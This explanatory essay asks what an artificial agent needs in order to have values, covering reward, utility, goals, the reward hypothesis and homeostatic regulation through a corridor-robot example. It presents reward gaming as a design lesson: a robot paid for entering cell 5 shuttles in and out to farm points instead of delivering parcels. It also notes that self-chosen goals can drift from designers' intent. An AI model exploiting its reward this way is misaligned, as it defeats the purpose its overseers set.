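# What an artificial agent needs in order to have values

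## What it means for an agent to have values

An artificial agent is a robot or program that receives observations and selects actions that affect what it observes next. Such an agent has values when it ranks outcomes as better or worse by standards that guide its choices. Most of the methods for studying how a machine could come to have values are from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. Decision theory explains when choices are consistent with one another. Philosophers, psychologists and roboticists disagree about what caring about an outcome involves and whether a machine can do it.

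The word "value" and related terms mean different things in different fields. In reinforcement learning, a value is a forecast of future reward. Decision theorists speak of utility, a number that represents how an agent ranks its options. In everyday speech, and in most writing about whether AI systems respect human interests, values are what someone cares about. A robot can store thousands of reward forecasts without obviously caring about anything, so it helps to distinguish these meanings before asking what an agent needs in order to have values.

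### A robot in a corridor

One example is a delivery robot in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. A charger stands in cell 1 and the delivery point is in cell 5. The robot's battery holds 15 units and has a preferred level of 10. Each step to a neighbouring cell uses one unit.

The corridor, the charger and the delivery point belong to the environment, which is everything the agent interacts with but cannot change at will. Haas points out in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, that researchers often also count parts of an agent's own body as environment. The robot's battery is an example, because the control program can change the charge only by driving the robot somewhere.

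A state is the agent's situation at one moment. This robot's state consists of its cell and its charge, so five cells and sixteen charge levels (0 to 15) give 80 states. An action is anything the agent can select, here a step left or a step right. A policy is the rule, fixed or learned, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state. One example is "Step left if the charge is 6 or lower, otherwise step right." This policy works when the robot leaves the charger at the preferred level of 10 units, since it reaches the delivery point with 6, turns round and gets back with 2. If the robot starts with a full battery, the policy fails because the robot arrives in cell 5 with 11 units and the rule still selects a step right, where there is no cell.

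Reward, finally, is a number that scores how good an immediate outcome is, by a standard that the designer supplies or builds in. The corridor has no reward so far, so nothing in the layout makes a delivery better than a flat battery. A designer could reward deliveries, a charge close to 10, or both, and each choice would produce a different robot. The two aims conflict because a round trip uses eight units of charge, so even a robot that starts with a full battery returns with 7, below the preferred level.

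### Reward and predicted value

Making coffee illustrates the difference between reward and predicted reward. Haas observes that drinking the coffee may be the only part that is worth anything in itself. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but it is still worth doing because it leads to drinking the coffee.

Numbers make this exact. Suppose grinding is a noisy chore with a reward of −1, brewing has a reward of 0 and drinking has a reward of 10. Reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from now on, counting later ones for less:

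total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after that, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ at 0.9, the total that begins with grinding is −1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10, or 7.1. The predicted value of a state or an action is the discounted total the agent expects from it. Grinding therefore has a negative reward but a high predicted value.

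The predicted value of an action can change even when the rewards stay the same. If the coffee machine breaks, the predicted value of grinding beans drops to −1, although coffee is as good as ever. It also drops to −1 for someone who habitually grinds the beans and then rushes off to work without making coffee, because predicted value always depends on the agent's policy, meaning what the agent will go on to do.

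The discount factor, γ, sets how far ahead the forecast reaches. As Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, only the immediate reward counts at γ = 0, so an agent would have no reason to grind beans for coffee it will drink later. As γ approaches 1, the agent becomes more far-sighted. Barto justifies discounting by mathematical convenience, since it is the simplest way to handle an interaction that may never end. A reward of 1 at every step forever has no finite sum, but with γ = 0.9 the discounted sum is 10. Discounting rewards in this way does not imply that a good thing is really worth less because it arrives later.

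Suppose the designer in the corridor example rewards only deliveries. Cell 4 then has a high predicted value when the battery has charge left, because the delivery point is one step away, and none when the battery is flat and the robot is stuck. The high number reflects the delivery that can follow, so it isn't a sign that the robot values cell 4 itself.

### Utility and coherent choice

Decision theory starts with an agent's preferences and derives numerical utilities from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two basic conditions on these preferences. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or ranks them equally. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. For a finite set of options, an agent's preferences meet both conditions exactly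 when there is a utility function *u* that assigns higher numbers to preferred options and equal numbers to options the agent ranks equally.

This also gives "coherent" a minimal meaning. The usual argument for transitivity, the money pump, also applies to robots. Suppose a robot will swap parcel A for parcel B and B for C, but strictly prefers A to C and will give up a unit of charge to swap back. After three trades it holds A again and has one unit less. If the swaps themselves use no charge, fifteen rounds of trades, all of which the robot agreed to, empty a full battery.

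An ordering alone does not settle choices under risk. *Values*, a short text from agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are), gives a simple example. Going left leaves the world as it is, while going right leads either to something good or to something bad. To choose, the agent needs to know how much better good is than neutral, and neutral than bad. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern measured these differences with lotteries. In the encyclopedia's illustration, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If they are indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok's utility is therefore 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. Because the scale is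 arbitrary, a utility of 4 means nothing by itself, and the numbers alone give no way to compare one agent's satisfaction with another's.

When judging machines, it also matters whether a utility function describes anything inside the agent. On the view popular among economists, preferences are just patterns of choice, so they are automatically complete, because the agent always ends up choosing something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take preferences to be judgements that explain the choices. Haas reports a similar split between neoclassical economists, who describe people *as if* they maximised an inner value, and neuroeconomists, who hold that the brain actually assigns such values. Any system with orderly behaviour has a utility function if the function only has to describe its choices, but if it has to describe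 something inside the system, someone must look inside and may not find one. According to *Values*, the utility function is an idealisation, and most real agents will have some other representation instead.

The literature uses "reward", "utility" and "value" inconsistently. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (2024) equates the utility function with the reward function, while course slides from Rose-Hulman (2020) use "value or utility function" for what is good in the long run. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) distinguishes more carefully between "instantaneous utility", the immediate score, and the "value function", which measures how promising the future looks. The difference matters because grinding coffee beans has a utility of −1 under one usage and 7.1 under another.

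### What an agent cares about

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) defines values as "systematic preferences", criteria by which someone evaluates options as better or worse. Some are absolute and rule an option in or out whatever else is true. Most are relative and must be weighed against others, as when the more sustainable product is also the less safe one. A criterion is more than a single preference because it also applies to new options. A shopper who values sustainability can use it to judge a product released this morning, which a bare list of past choices wouldn't cover.

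Current work on AI often borrows these criteria from psychology. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a benchmark for the values of AI agents, includes dimensions such as security, sense of belonging and self-respect, where self-respect means being self-assured and proud of oneself. It is unclear what software would have to do to count as proud of itself. The inventories are designed for a being with a body, a family and a reputation, and a score on one of them may not correspond to any standard the software uses to make choices.

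An agent can also act in line with a value without having it. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) separates systems whose activities align with human values from artificial moral agents, which would share them, and warns that nothing guarantees that a moral agent's values would match ours. Suppose an engineer limits the corridor robot's motors so that it can never block a fire door. The robot now acts in line with the engineer's concern for safety, but safety plays no part in how it ranks anything, so nothing would keep it from blocking a fire door if the limiter failed.

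The useful definition of "values" for building or assessing an agent is therefore the one given at the start of this discussion: the standards the agent uses to rank outcomes and guide its choices. A spreadsheet that ranks hotels doesn't have values in this sense because it doesn't choose one, and neither does a vending machine, because it drops cans without ranking them. The definition doesn't require feeling, consciousness, or the drive to stay alive, which Heylighen considers the origin of values. He holds that language models, the systems behind chatbots, lack that drive and have no autonomous goals, though they implicitly absorb human values from the text they learn from.

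### The least an agent needs

An agent can be very simple. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes one as a mapping from sequences of percepts to actions, and *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, a research programme in reinforcement learning, notes that perception plus a policy can serve as a minimal agent. A lookup table with 80 entries would be enough for the corridor, and it need not contain any ranking of outcomes. What is the least an agent must have to rank outcomes and select coherently among competing actions?

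A working answer is that an agent needs goals, valuation, value prediction and self-regulation. Goals are outcomes or conditions that the agent's behaviour is organised to bring about or maintain, and without them it has no basis for ranking its options. Valuation is the assignment of better or worse to outcomes and options, given those goals and the agent's circumstances. A delivery robot needs it to weigh a delivery against three units of charge. The robot needs value prediction because in cell 3 it is two steps from anything that matters and must still choose a direction. Self-regulation means monitoring its own condition or conduct against a standard and correcting deviations, and without it the robot will eventually stop in the middle of the corridor. The agent uses all four when it chooses an action.

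There is no standard list of what an agent needs in order to have values. Sutton (2022), looking for a model of the intelligent agent that several disciplines could share, names perception, decision-making, internal evaluation and a world model as the internal components. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) uses only three functions, one for beliefs, one that assigns values to decisions and one that selects a decision. In its worked model, a decision has a value of 1 if the matching belief is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) emphasizes conflict. Norms determine what is permitted, and when goals compete, a value system balances costs, benefits and risks to determine what is preferred.

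The list most similar to the working list comes from robotics. Yang (2023), in *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics*, surveys artificial value systems and relays four properties that such a system should have, with the value systems of primates as the benchmark: prediction, independence from any particular task, self-regulation and development, and value-based learning. Self-regulation is on both lists. Prediction only partly overlaps with value prediction, since Yang means forecasting the events an action will lead to, not the reward. Goals and valuation are not listed separately, presumably because a "value system" already includes them. Task independence and value-based learning concern how a robot should develop. It should learn in a general way with little human help, and its values should adjust the learning itself, for instance its speed. These are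 reasonable requirements for a machine meant to mature like a young animal, but they are too strong as a minimum, because a system that learns nothing new may still rank outcomes and choose coherently.

Four familiar systems show that a system can have some of the capacities without the others. The last row describes the corridor robot after a designer has given it all four capacities.

| System | Goals | Self-regulation | Valuation | Value prediction |
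|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes: keep the room at a set temperature | No: it corrects the room, not itself | Barely: too cold or warm enough | No |
| Image classifier | None in use | No | No: it scores labels as likely, not as good | No |
| Chess program | Yes: win the game | Little: at most it budgets its clock | Yes: a win over a draw, a draw over a loss | Yes: it scores unfinished positions |
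| Learning robot | Yes: deliver parcels and stay charged | Yes: it tracks and restores its own charge | Yes: it weighs a delivery against lost charge | Yes: it learns forecasts from experience |

Some of these entries are arguable. The image classifier is not an agent in the sense used here, because the label it gives one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. The thermostat has a goal only in a weak sense. The chess program doesn't fit the working list well, because it ranks outcomes and chooses well with almost no self-regulation. This suggests that self-regulation may be necessary only for agents that can run down or break.

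But the chess program never has to compare unlike things, because everything in chess matters only for its effect on the result of the game. The corridor robot must when it is in cell 3 with 5 units of charge. If it goes right, it makes the delivery with 3 units left but runs out of charge in cell 2 on the way home, one step short of the charger. If it goes left, it reaches the charger with 3 units left, but the parcel is late.

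## Giving the agent goals

The robot in cell 3 faces a dilemma only if it has goals. An observer can attribute goals to almost anything. One could describe a river as trying to reach the sea by the easiest route, although the slope of the land is enough to explain its course. Someone who builds or judges an agent needs to know whether a goal belongs to the agent or is only a handy description.

### Whose goal it is

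In a short 2016 essay, which Matuschak summarises in *Rich Sutton*, Sutton follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that a system has a goal when treating it as having one is a useful way to understand its behaviour. A householder can predict the heating by treating the thermostat as trying to keep the room at 20 degrees, while an electrician who knows the circuit doesn't need to. The drawback of this definition is that the thermostat has a goal for the householder but not for the electrician.

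In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) instead bases goals on a fact about the system's history. He starts from biological functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping made earlier hearts persist, and it can do this well or badly. But a heart does not pursue anything. For Butlin, goals belong to whole systems, which acquire them only through a particular kind of learning.

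Learning alone does not give a system goals. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a system acts when it has learned to respond to some feature of its surroundings through an internal state that tracks the feature. By this standard, a bird that learns to peck at red pellets acts, but so does AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity inside AlexNet tracks pandas and leads to the label "panda", yet it is hard to say what goal AlexNet would be pursuing.

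Butlin argues that the difference lies in what the training could teach. AlexNet learned by supervised learning. For each picture, the training procedure compared the network's answer with the correct one and adjusted the network to reduce the error. A reinforcement learner receives a reward instead of the correct answer. It also receives a new situation, which, unlike a classifier's next picture, depends partly on what it has just done. Butlin's example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. A move may score no points and still be the only way to reach a part of the game where points are available, so DQN could play well only by learning to exploit the effects of its moves.

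Butlin therefore has a single test for agency and for goals. The system's outputs must result from a learning process that uses information about how outputs change later inputs, and that works to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode. In the corridor, a step right from cell 3 earns no reward itself, but a robot trained by reinforcement learns to take it because it leads to deliveries. The test excludes a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best, because pulling a lever does not change the situation the program faces next.

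A copied policy is a harder case for Butlin's view. Suppose robot A learns the corridor by reinforcement, and its engineers then freeze its policy as a table of 80 entries. Robot B then learns by supervised learning to reproduce A's choice in every state. On Butlin's view, A still has the goal of delivering parcels and B has none, because the usefulness of each step shaped A's table directly but affected B's only through the examples it copied. Yet the robots behave identically, and an engineer who read both tables could not tell them apart. Butlin accepts such consequences, and even holds that a perfect replica of a living adult, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent.

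That is hard to accept if we attribute goals to predict behaviour, because A and B would both drive to the old place if someone moved the charger. Butlin's claim is easier to defend as an account of why the table contains what it does. History does matter in practice if A keeps learning, because A could then discover the charger's new location, while B would need new examples. B also has a goal under the looser definition given earlier, as does a chess program that plans with rules its programmer supplied. Butlin excludes the chess program because it has learned nothing.

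Language models are also a borderline case. In basic training, a model predicts the next word of an existing text, which its prediction does not change. Butlin therefore denied that models with only this training are agents, although in use they add each word they produce to their own input. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to teach language models mathematical reasoning, as Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) mention in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*. When a model writes a long answer and is rewarded for it, its earlier words affect what it reads next, so by Butlin's test such a model more plausibly has goals.

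Other accounts require more than a history of reward. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) argues that systems that search ahead with a model of the environment can do something that can reasonably be called acting for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that any agent must be able to model what would happen under different actions, which would rule out both A and B.

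### Whether reward can express every goal

If reinforcement learners get their goals through reward, it matters which goals a reward can express. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" is "well thought of" as the "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", the reward. A scalar signal is a single number, and the expected value of the sum is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates the hypothesis to 2004.

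Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the hypothesis by imagining a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learner, Bob, through reward alone. Alice may specify the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. Her reward function must be Markov, meaning that the reward depends only on the current step and not on what happened earlier. Abel and colleagues proved that each kind of task includes some that no Markov reward function can express, such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state records only the robot's position.

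A little algebra shows why. Suppose the delivery robot passes two doorways and can keep to the left or the right wall at each. The designer accepts either side, provided the robot keeps to the same side both times, so that people can predict where it will be. Let *a* be the reward at the first doorway and *b* the reward at the second, with any discount included. The totals are:

- left, left: a(L) + b(L)
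- right, right: a(R) + b(R)
- left, right: a(L) + b(R)
- right, left: a(R) + b(L)

The two acceptable totals have the same sum as the two unacceptable ones, so whatever numbers the designer picks, the acceptable policies cannot both score higher than both of the others. The designer can fix this by including the side chosen at the first doorway in the state, so that the reward at the second can depend on it.

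Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward function could make exactly the policies in each set best. In nearly every setting, no reward function worked for some of the sets, and this happened more often when the policies in a set differed more from one another.

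A reward also cannot distinguish two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) does not count this as a failure, because it defines goals as preferences over what happens, and the same things happen under both policies. But people often care what an agent would do in situations that have not arisen. A robot that would block a fire door if its limiter failed is worse than one that wouldn't, even if the limiter never fails.

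Bowling and colleagues then found exactly when the hypothesis, as they read it, holds. A Markov reward can express a goal if and only if the preferences that make up the goal meet five conditions. Completeness and transitivity are the two conditions from decision theory described earlier. Independence requires that if A is at least as good as B, then a gamble between A and C is at least as good as the same gamble between B and C. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

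The fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference, concerns time. If the same event *t* comes before two possible futures, it may shrink the difference between them or leave it unchanged, but it may not reverse their order. When all five conditions hold, the utility *u* of a history that begins with *t* and continues with *h* is

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where *r* is the reward and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may vary with the event. The doorway task breaks this condition. After a left at the first doorway, left is the better choice at the second, and after a right it is the worse one, so no fixed ranking of the second choice will do.

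Rules about averages can violate independence. Suppose a robot must maximise deliveries while blocking no more than one fire door a day on average. Plan A makes four deliveries a day and blocks one door, while plan B makes eight and blocks two. A is better because B breaks the rule. Now suppose the robot flips a coin each morning and either follows the plan or stays idle, making no deliveries and blocking no doors. Plan A now averages two deliveries and half a blocked door a day. Plan B averages four deliveries and one blocked door, which the rule allows, so B is better. Engineers have good reasons to write such rules, but no reward function over the same outcomes can reproduce these preferences.

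A Markov reward may also fail to capture risk aversion. Suppose an agent gets 0 or 1 point by chance, then chooses whether to add a point. If it dislikes variation enough, it will add a point only after getting 0, so that it always ends with 1. A Markov reward cannot produce this behavior unless the state includes the result of the chance event. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) identifies other tasks that such rewards cannot express, including tasks with several objectives and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does.

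Completeness may be the most contentious condition when applied to values. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that some philosophers consider happiness and justice incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. A designer who writes a reward function has already rejected that view, perhaps without noticing.

### One number or several

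A related dispute concerns how much reward can explain. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed in *Reward is enough* (2021) that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. Glukhov (2022) objects in *Reward is not enough* that this fails to account for much of what it is meant to cover, including perception, language, imitation and social intelligence. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a reply to Silver and colleagues by Peter Vamplew and co-authors, instead objects to representing reward as a single number. They favour vector rewards, which keep a separate number for each objective. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) extended the argument to AI safety in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*.

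The five conditions show where the two sides differ about goals. If a designer can say how many late parcels are as bad as one flat battery, a single number will do, and separate numbers are mainly a convenience. But if the designer insists that no number of parcels could make up for any risk of a flat battery, continuity fails because there is no break-even point, and no exchange rate captures the goal. Bowling and colleagues grant that vector rewards can express more, but only by giving up at least one of the conditions. Even with separate numbers, the robot in cell 3 must go left or right, so it needs a rule for ranking one pair of numbers against another.

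### A reward written by hand

The designer usually writes the agent's standard. This is easy for chess, where a win can score 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The designer can read the rule, discuss it with colleagues and change it. Writing a standard is much harder elsewhere. Abel and colleagues cite the difficulty of deciding how much to penalize scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork, and evidence that people who reward an agent by hand tend to respond to its conduct as a whole, not just its latest action.

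The corridor is simple enough to show how a sensible-looking reward goes wrong. Suppose the robot picks up parcels in cell 1, where the charger instantly restores its battery to 10 units, and the designer awards one point each time the robot enters cell 5. The robot makes its first delivery and has 6 units left. The designer expects it to go back for another parcel, but stepping out of cell 5 and in again earns a point for only two units of charge. These are the discounted totals from that moment on:

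| After the first delivery | Total at γ = 0.9 | Total at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight back for the next parcel, every time | 0.84 | 12.1 |
| Step out and in once, then go back, every time | 1.98 | 19.9 |
| Step out and in until the battery is flat | 2.22 | 2.9 |

At γ = 0.9, the best of these policies is to move in and out of cell 5 three times and then stay there permanently, after delivering one parcel. A robot with a higher discount factor manages its battery, but it still wastes two steps on every trip and reaches the charger with no charge left. Both robots do what the reward favours, so neither has malfunctioned. Raising the discount factor changes the misbehaviour but doesn't remove it.

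The designer can fix this by giving the point only when the agent enters cell 5 *with a parcel*, so that shuttling earns nothing. But the reward can depend on the parcel only if the state includes whether the agent is carrying one, so the designer must also double the number of states from 80 to 160.

Part of the difficulty is that designers use reward both to define the task and to guide the agent as it learns. A point for every step to the right might help an untrained agent find cell 5, but the agent would also earn points by pacing back and forth in the middle of the corridor.

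Abel and colleagues also offer algorithms that avoid guesswork. Given a task and a fully described environment, the algorithms either return a reward function that expresses the task or report that none exists. They tried one on a small grid with a fire, a goal and a 35 per cent chance of slipping sideways. The acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, the agent had to choose a move that could not take it into the flames and rely on a slip to carry it forward. An agent trained with the computed reward quickly learned one of these policies. The ordinary reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, favoured slightly different behaviour. However, the designer had to know the right policies beforehand. Abel and colleagues also proved that there may be no single reward function that expresses a task in two environments, even if the task can be expressed in each separately.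 A designer who is unsure where the robot will work may therefore have no correct reward to write.

### Rewards without a designer

Animals have goals even though nobody specifies their rewards. Juechems and Summerfield call this the "reward paradox" in *Where does value come from?* A program playing a video game can receive its points through a channel separate from its other inputs, but an animal has no such channel. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace reach it as sensations like any others, so it has to work out for itself how good they are.

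One answer is that evolution set the reward function. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for basic needs such as hunger, where dedicated brain circuits signal what the body lacks, but they doubt that it explains all rewards. A hamburger is worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, and even less to a committed vegetarian, and it is odd to treat the vegetarian's moral conviction as part of the external environment. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, add that people find an enormous variety of things rewarding, including Sudoku, and that evolution is too slow to have produced a reward for each.

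Engineers can still imitate evolution. David Ackley and Michael Littman, and later Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto, separated the outer standard, by which a designer or evolution judges an agent, from the reward the agent learns from. A search process can then try many reward functions, train an agent on each, and keep the ones whose agents do best by the outer standard. If the outer standard for the corridor were parcels delivered in a month, the search might produce a reward that includes a bonus for a charged battery. No one would have specified that bonus, but it would help keep the robots from getting stranded.

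Searching for a reward spares the designer from guessing which intermediate rewards will help. But it takes a lot of computation, because every candidate requires training another agent, and the chosen reward may work only under the conditions of the search. The designer also still has to do the hardest part, which is writing the standard used to judge the candidates. If that standard counted entries into cell 5, the search would find a reward that trains the agent to move in and out of cell 5 repeatedly.

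The remaining option is for the agent to produce its own standard. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people and animals compute reward from the distance between their current state and the state they seek, and they apply this idea both to thirst and to aims such as financial security. Researchers have also given artificial agents intrinsic motivation, for example a reward for novelty or for gaining control over their surroundings. Such rewards often speed up learning and keep an agent active when it receives no other reward. But Juechems and Summerfield note that most of these systems add curiosity to an external reward rather than replacing it, so they only partly explain where rewards come from. A robot rewarded only for novelty would soon find nothing new in a corridor of five cells, and it would have no reason to deliver anything.

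An agent could also choose its own goals. Molinaro and Collins treat this as a decision like any other, in which the agent estimates the value of each possible goal and picks one. People learn these values from experience, and tend to return to tasks they have succeeded at. They also infer them, as when someone decides to become a doctor because of the expected salary, or learn them from other people. Agents that choose their own goals are flexible, because nobody has to foresee every goal. Molinaro and Collins acknowledge that the process is circular, since goals determine what counts as rewarding and rewards determine which goals seem worth having. They think this circularity may help explain habits and addiction. It also means that an agent that chooses its goals still needs some initial standard for choosing them, and that its choices may drift from what its engineer intended. Even an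 agent with a fixed reward can learn a different goal from the one its designers trained it for.

### Goals that shape what the agent sees

So far, we have defined the states first and then used the goal to score them. Evidence from people and animals suggests that the goal also affects how the states are defined. Molinaro and Collins describe two skiers on the same slope, one looking for friends and the other trying to win a slalom race. They will notice different things, consider different moves and find different outcomes rewarding.

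Several experiments support the idea that goals affect how the brain processes objects and events. In one, monkeys judged either the colour or the motion of the same moving dots, and activity in the prefrontal cortex depended on which task they were doing. In another, people in a brain scanner imagined using objects to anchor a boat or to start a fire, and the responses in several cortical areas reflected how useful an object was for the current goal, not just what it was. Goals also affect how rewarding an outcome is. Runners' satisfaction with a marathon, for example, depends on the time they were aiming for.

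Amir and colleagues formalize this idea. They define a goal as a ranking of experience distributions, each of which describes how likely an agent is to go through different sequences of actions and observations. Distributions that the goal ranks equally form a single "telic state", from the Greek word for an end or purpose. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat every route there as the same. If they also want coffee on the way, the routes divide into those that pass the café and those that don't. On this account, the goal determines both which differences matter and which outcomes are better, so the agent does not start with a neutral list of situations and then attach rewards to them.

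The proposal is theoretical, and the experiments on monkeys and people do not establish that a machine has to work this way. DQN, for example, learned all its games from the same kind of screen input. But designers already choose an agent's states by hand to suit its goal, whereas under Amir and colleagues' proposal the goal would determine them. When the corridor robot was rewarded for entering cell 5, its states did not need to include whether it was carrying a parcel. Once its goal was to deliver parcels, each of its 80 states had to be split into two, one with a parcel and one without.

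## Regulating its own condition and conduct

Unlike the corridor robot's other goal, delivering parcels, staying charged concerns the robot itself. Engineers usually implement such goals with feedback control, which needs a variable to regulate, a set point (the preferred level of that variable), an error (the gap between the current and preferred levels) and a correction that reduces the error. The robot's variable is its battery charge and its set point is 10 units, so with 6 units left the error is 4.

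The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier described human self-regulation in much the same terms. Muraven (2017), in *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation*, summarises their model as a four-part loop that monitors the current state, monitors the ideal state, compares the two, and acts to reduce the difference.

A thermostat corrects its error by flipping a switch, but the robot has to travel. Suppose it is in cell 4 with 6 units. A step in either direction uses a unit and raises the error to 5, so a controller that looks only one step ahead has no basis for choosing a direction. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, find the same gap in classical feedback models of hunger and thirst, which can specify the correction "go eat" but don't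 explain how an animal finds food in an uncertain world. Reinforcement learning explains how an animal could learn to find food, but assumes that food is rewarding without explaining why. They combined the two theories so that each fills the other's gap.

### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin call the distance between an agent's internal variables and their set points its drive, D. Reward is the fall in drive from one moment to the next:

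r = D(t) − D(t+1)

For the battery alone, the simplest drive is the distance between the charge and its set point, here 10. Five units of charge are worth +5 to a robot at level 4, because they reduce its drive from 6 to 1. At level 9 they are worth −3, because the charge overshoots to 14 and the drive rises from 1 to 4. The designer does not have to decide what charging is worth on each occasion, which partly resolves the paradox of reward. But someone or something still has to choose the variables and their set points.

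With several variables, the drive is

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where hᵢ is the current level of variable i, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m determine the shape of the curve. Keramati and Gutkin make n larger than m and both larger than 1. If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive for the battery alone is the error squared. Two units of charge are then worth 20 at level 4 but only 4 at level 8, so charging is worth more to a robot that needs it more. If the motor is also 6 degrees too hot, the value of those two units at level 4 drops from 20 to about 11.5, because part of the drive now comes from a problem that charging cannot fix. This matches evidence that hungry rats work harder for food and that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

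The curve also makes the agent averse to risk. At level 6, two units for certain are worth 12, while an even chance of four units or none is worth 8 on average. The match with animal behaviour is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because Keramati and Gutkin chose the shape of the curve to produce these effects.

### Why later rewards must count for less

If reward is a fall in drive, does an agent that maximises reward actually stay near its set points? It does, provided that it discounts later rewards. The discounted total is

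total = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Here D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁ is the drive after one step. D₁ appears twice, once multiplied by −1 and once by γ, and D₂ appears with −γ and γ². Collecting the terms gives

total = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

Because the starting drive is fixed and 1 − γ is positive, the policy that maximizes total reward also minimizes the discounted sum of deviations. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the set point. It also holds for a run that never ends if the drive is bounded, and the robot's simple drive can never exceed 10.

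When γ is 1, all the terms between the first and last cancel, leaving the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. The agent can then stray any distance if it eventually returns. The two corridor trips below show the difference. Both take eight steps, and begin and end at the charger with 10 units.

| Trip | Deviation after each step | Total at γ = 1 | Total at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step to cell 2 and back, four times | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | −0.30 |
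| Go to cell 5 and back once | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 0 | 0 | −1.87 |

Barto justified discounting by its mathematical convenience, while Keramati and Gutkin argue that an agent with this kind of reward needs to discount to stay stable.

The table also shows that a robot with no other reward would never deliver anything, because it does best by pacing beside the charger. At γ = 0.9, a delivery must be worth about 2.2 points to justify the round trip. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) combines the two kinds of reward by taking the task reward and subtracting a penalty for internal deviations. It suggests regulating other variables too, including motor strain, heat and the agent's own uncertainty. Subtracting this penalty is nearly the same as rewarding each fall in drive, as the derivation above shows. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 0.1 per unit of deviation ranks policies exactly as that reward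 does. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) derives Keramati and Gutkin's reward as a special case of a general method for turning problems of this kind into ordinary reinforcement learning.

An agent that maximises the discounted total will sometimes accept a larger error now to avoid a worse one later. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of fever, in which a rise in temperature helps the body fight an infection.

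The agent can also act before any error exists. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, animals received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive cue. Their body temperature dropped sharply on the first day, but by the eighth day it no longer dropped. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Simulated agents with the drive-based reward learned the same response. In the corridor, a robot that could charge to 14 before a delivery would start 4 units above its set point, but its deviations over the trip would add up to 16 instead of 28.

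### What happens when agents learn to regulate themselves

Learning by trial and error is dangerous when errors can be fatal. Keramati and Gutkin argue that their agent is unlikely to stray too far from its set point. At first it moves at random, so it rarely takes many steps in the same direction, and each step away from the set point makes it less likely to repeat that step. They started agents 30 units from the set point and let them move one unit at a time. One agent stayed within 40 units of the set point for a million trials. Across 100,000 agents with 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61. These results are reassuring only if the agent can survive a deviation of 61, and the simulation did not include death from straying too far. The corridor robot stops for good at a deviation of 10, so it would be safer to train it in simulation first.

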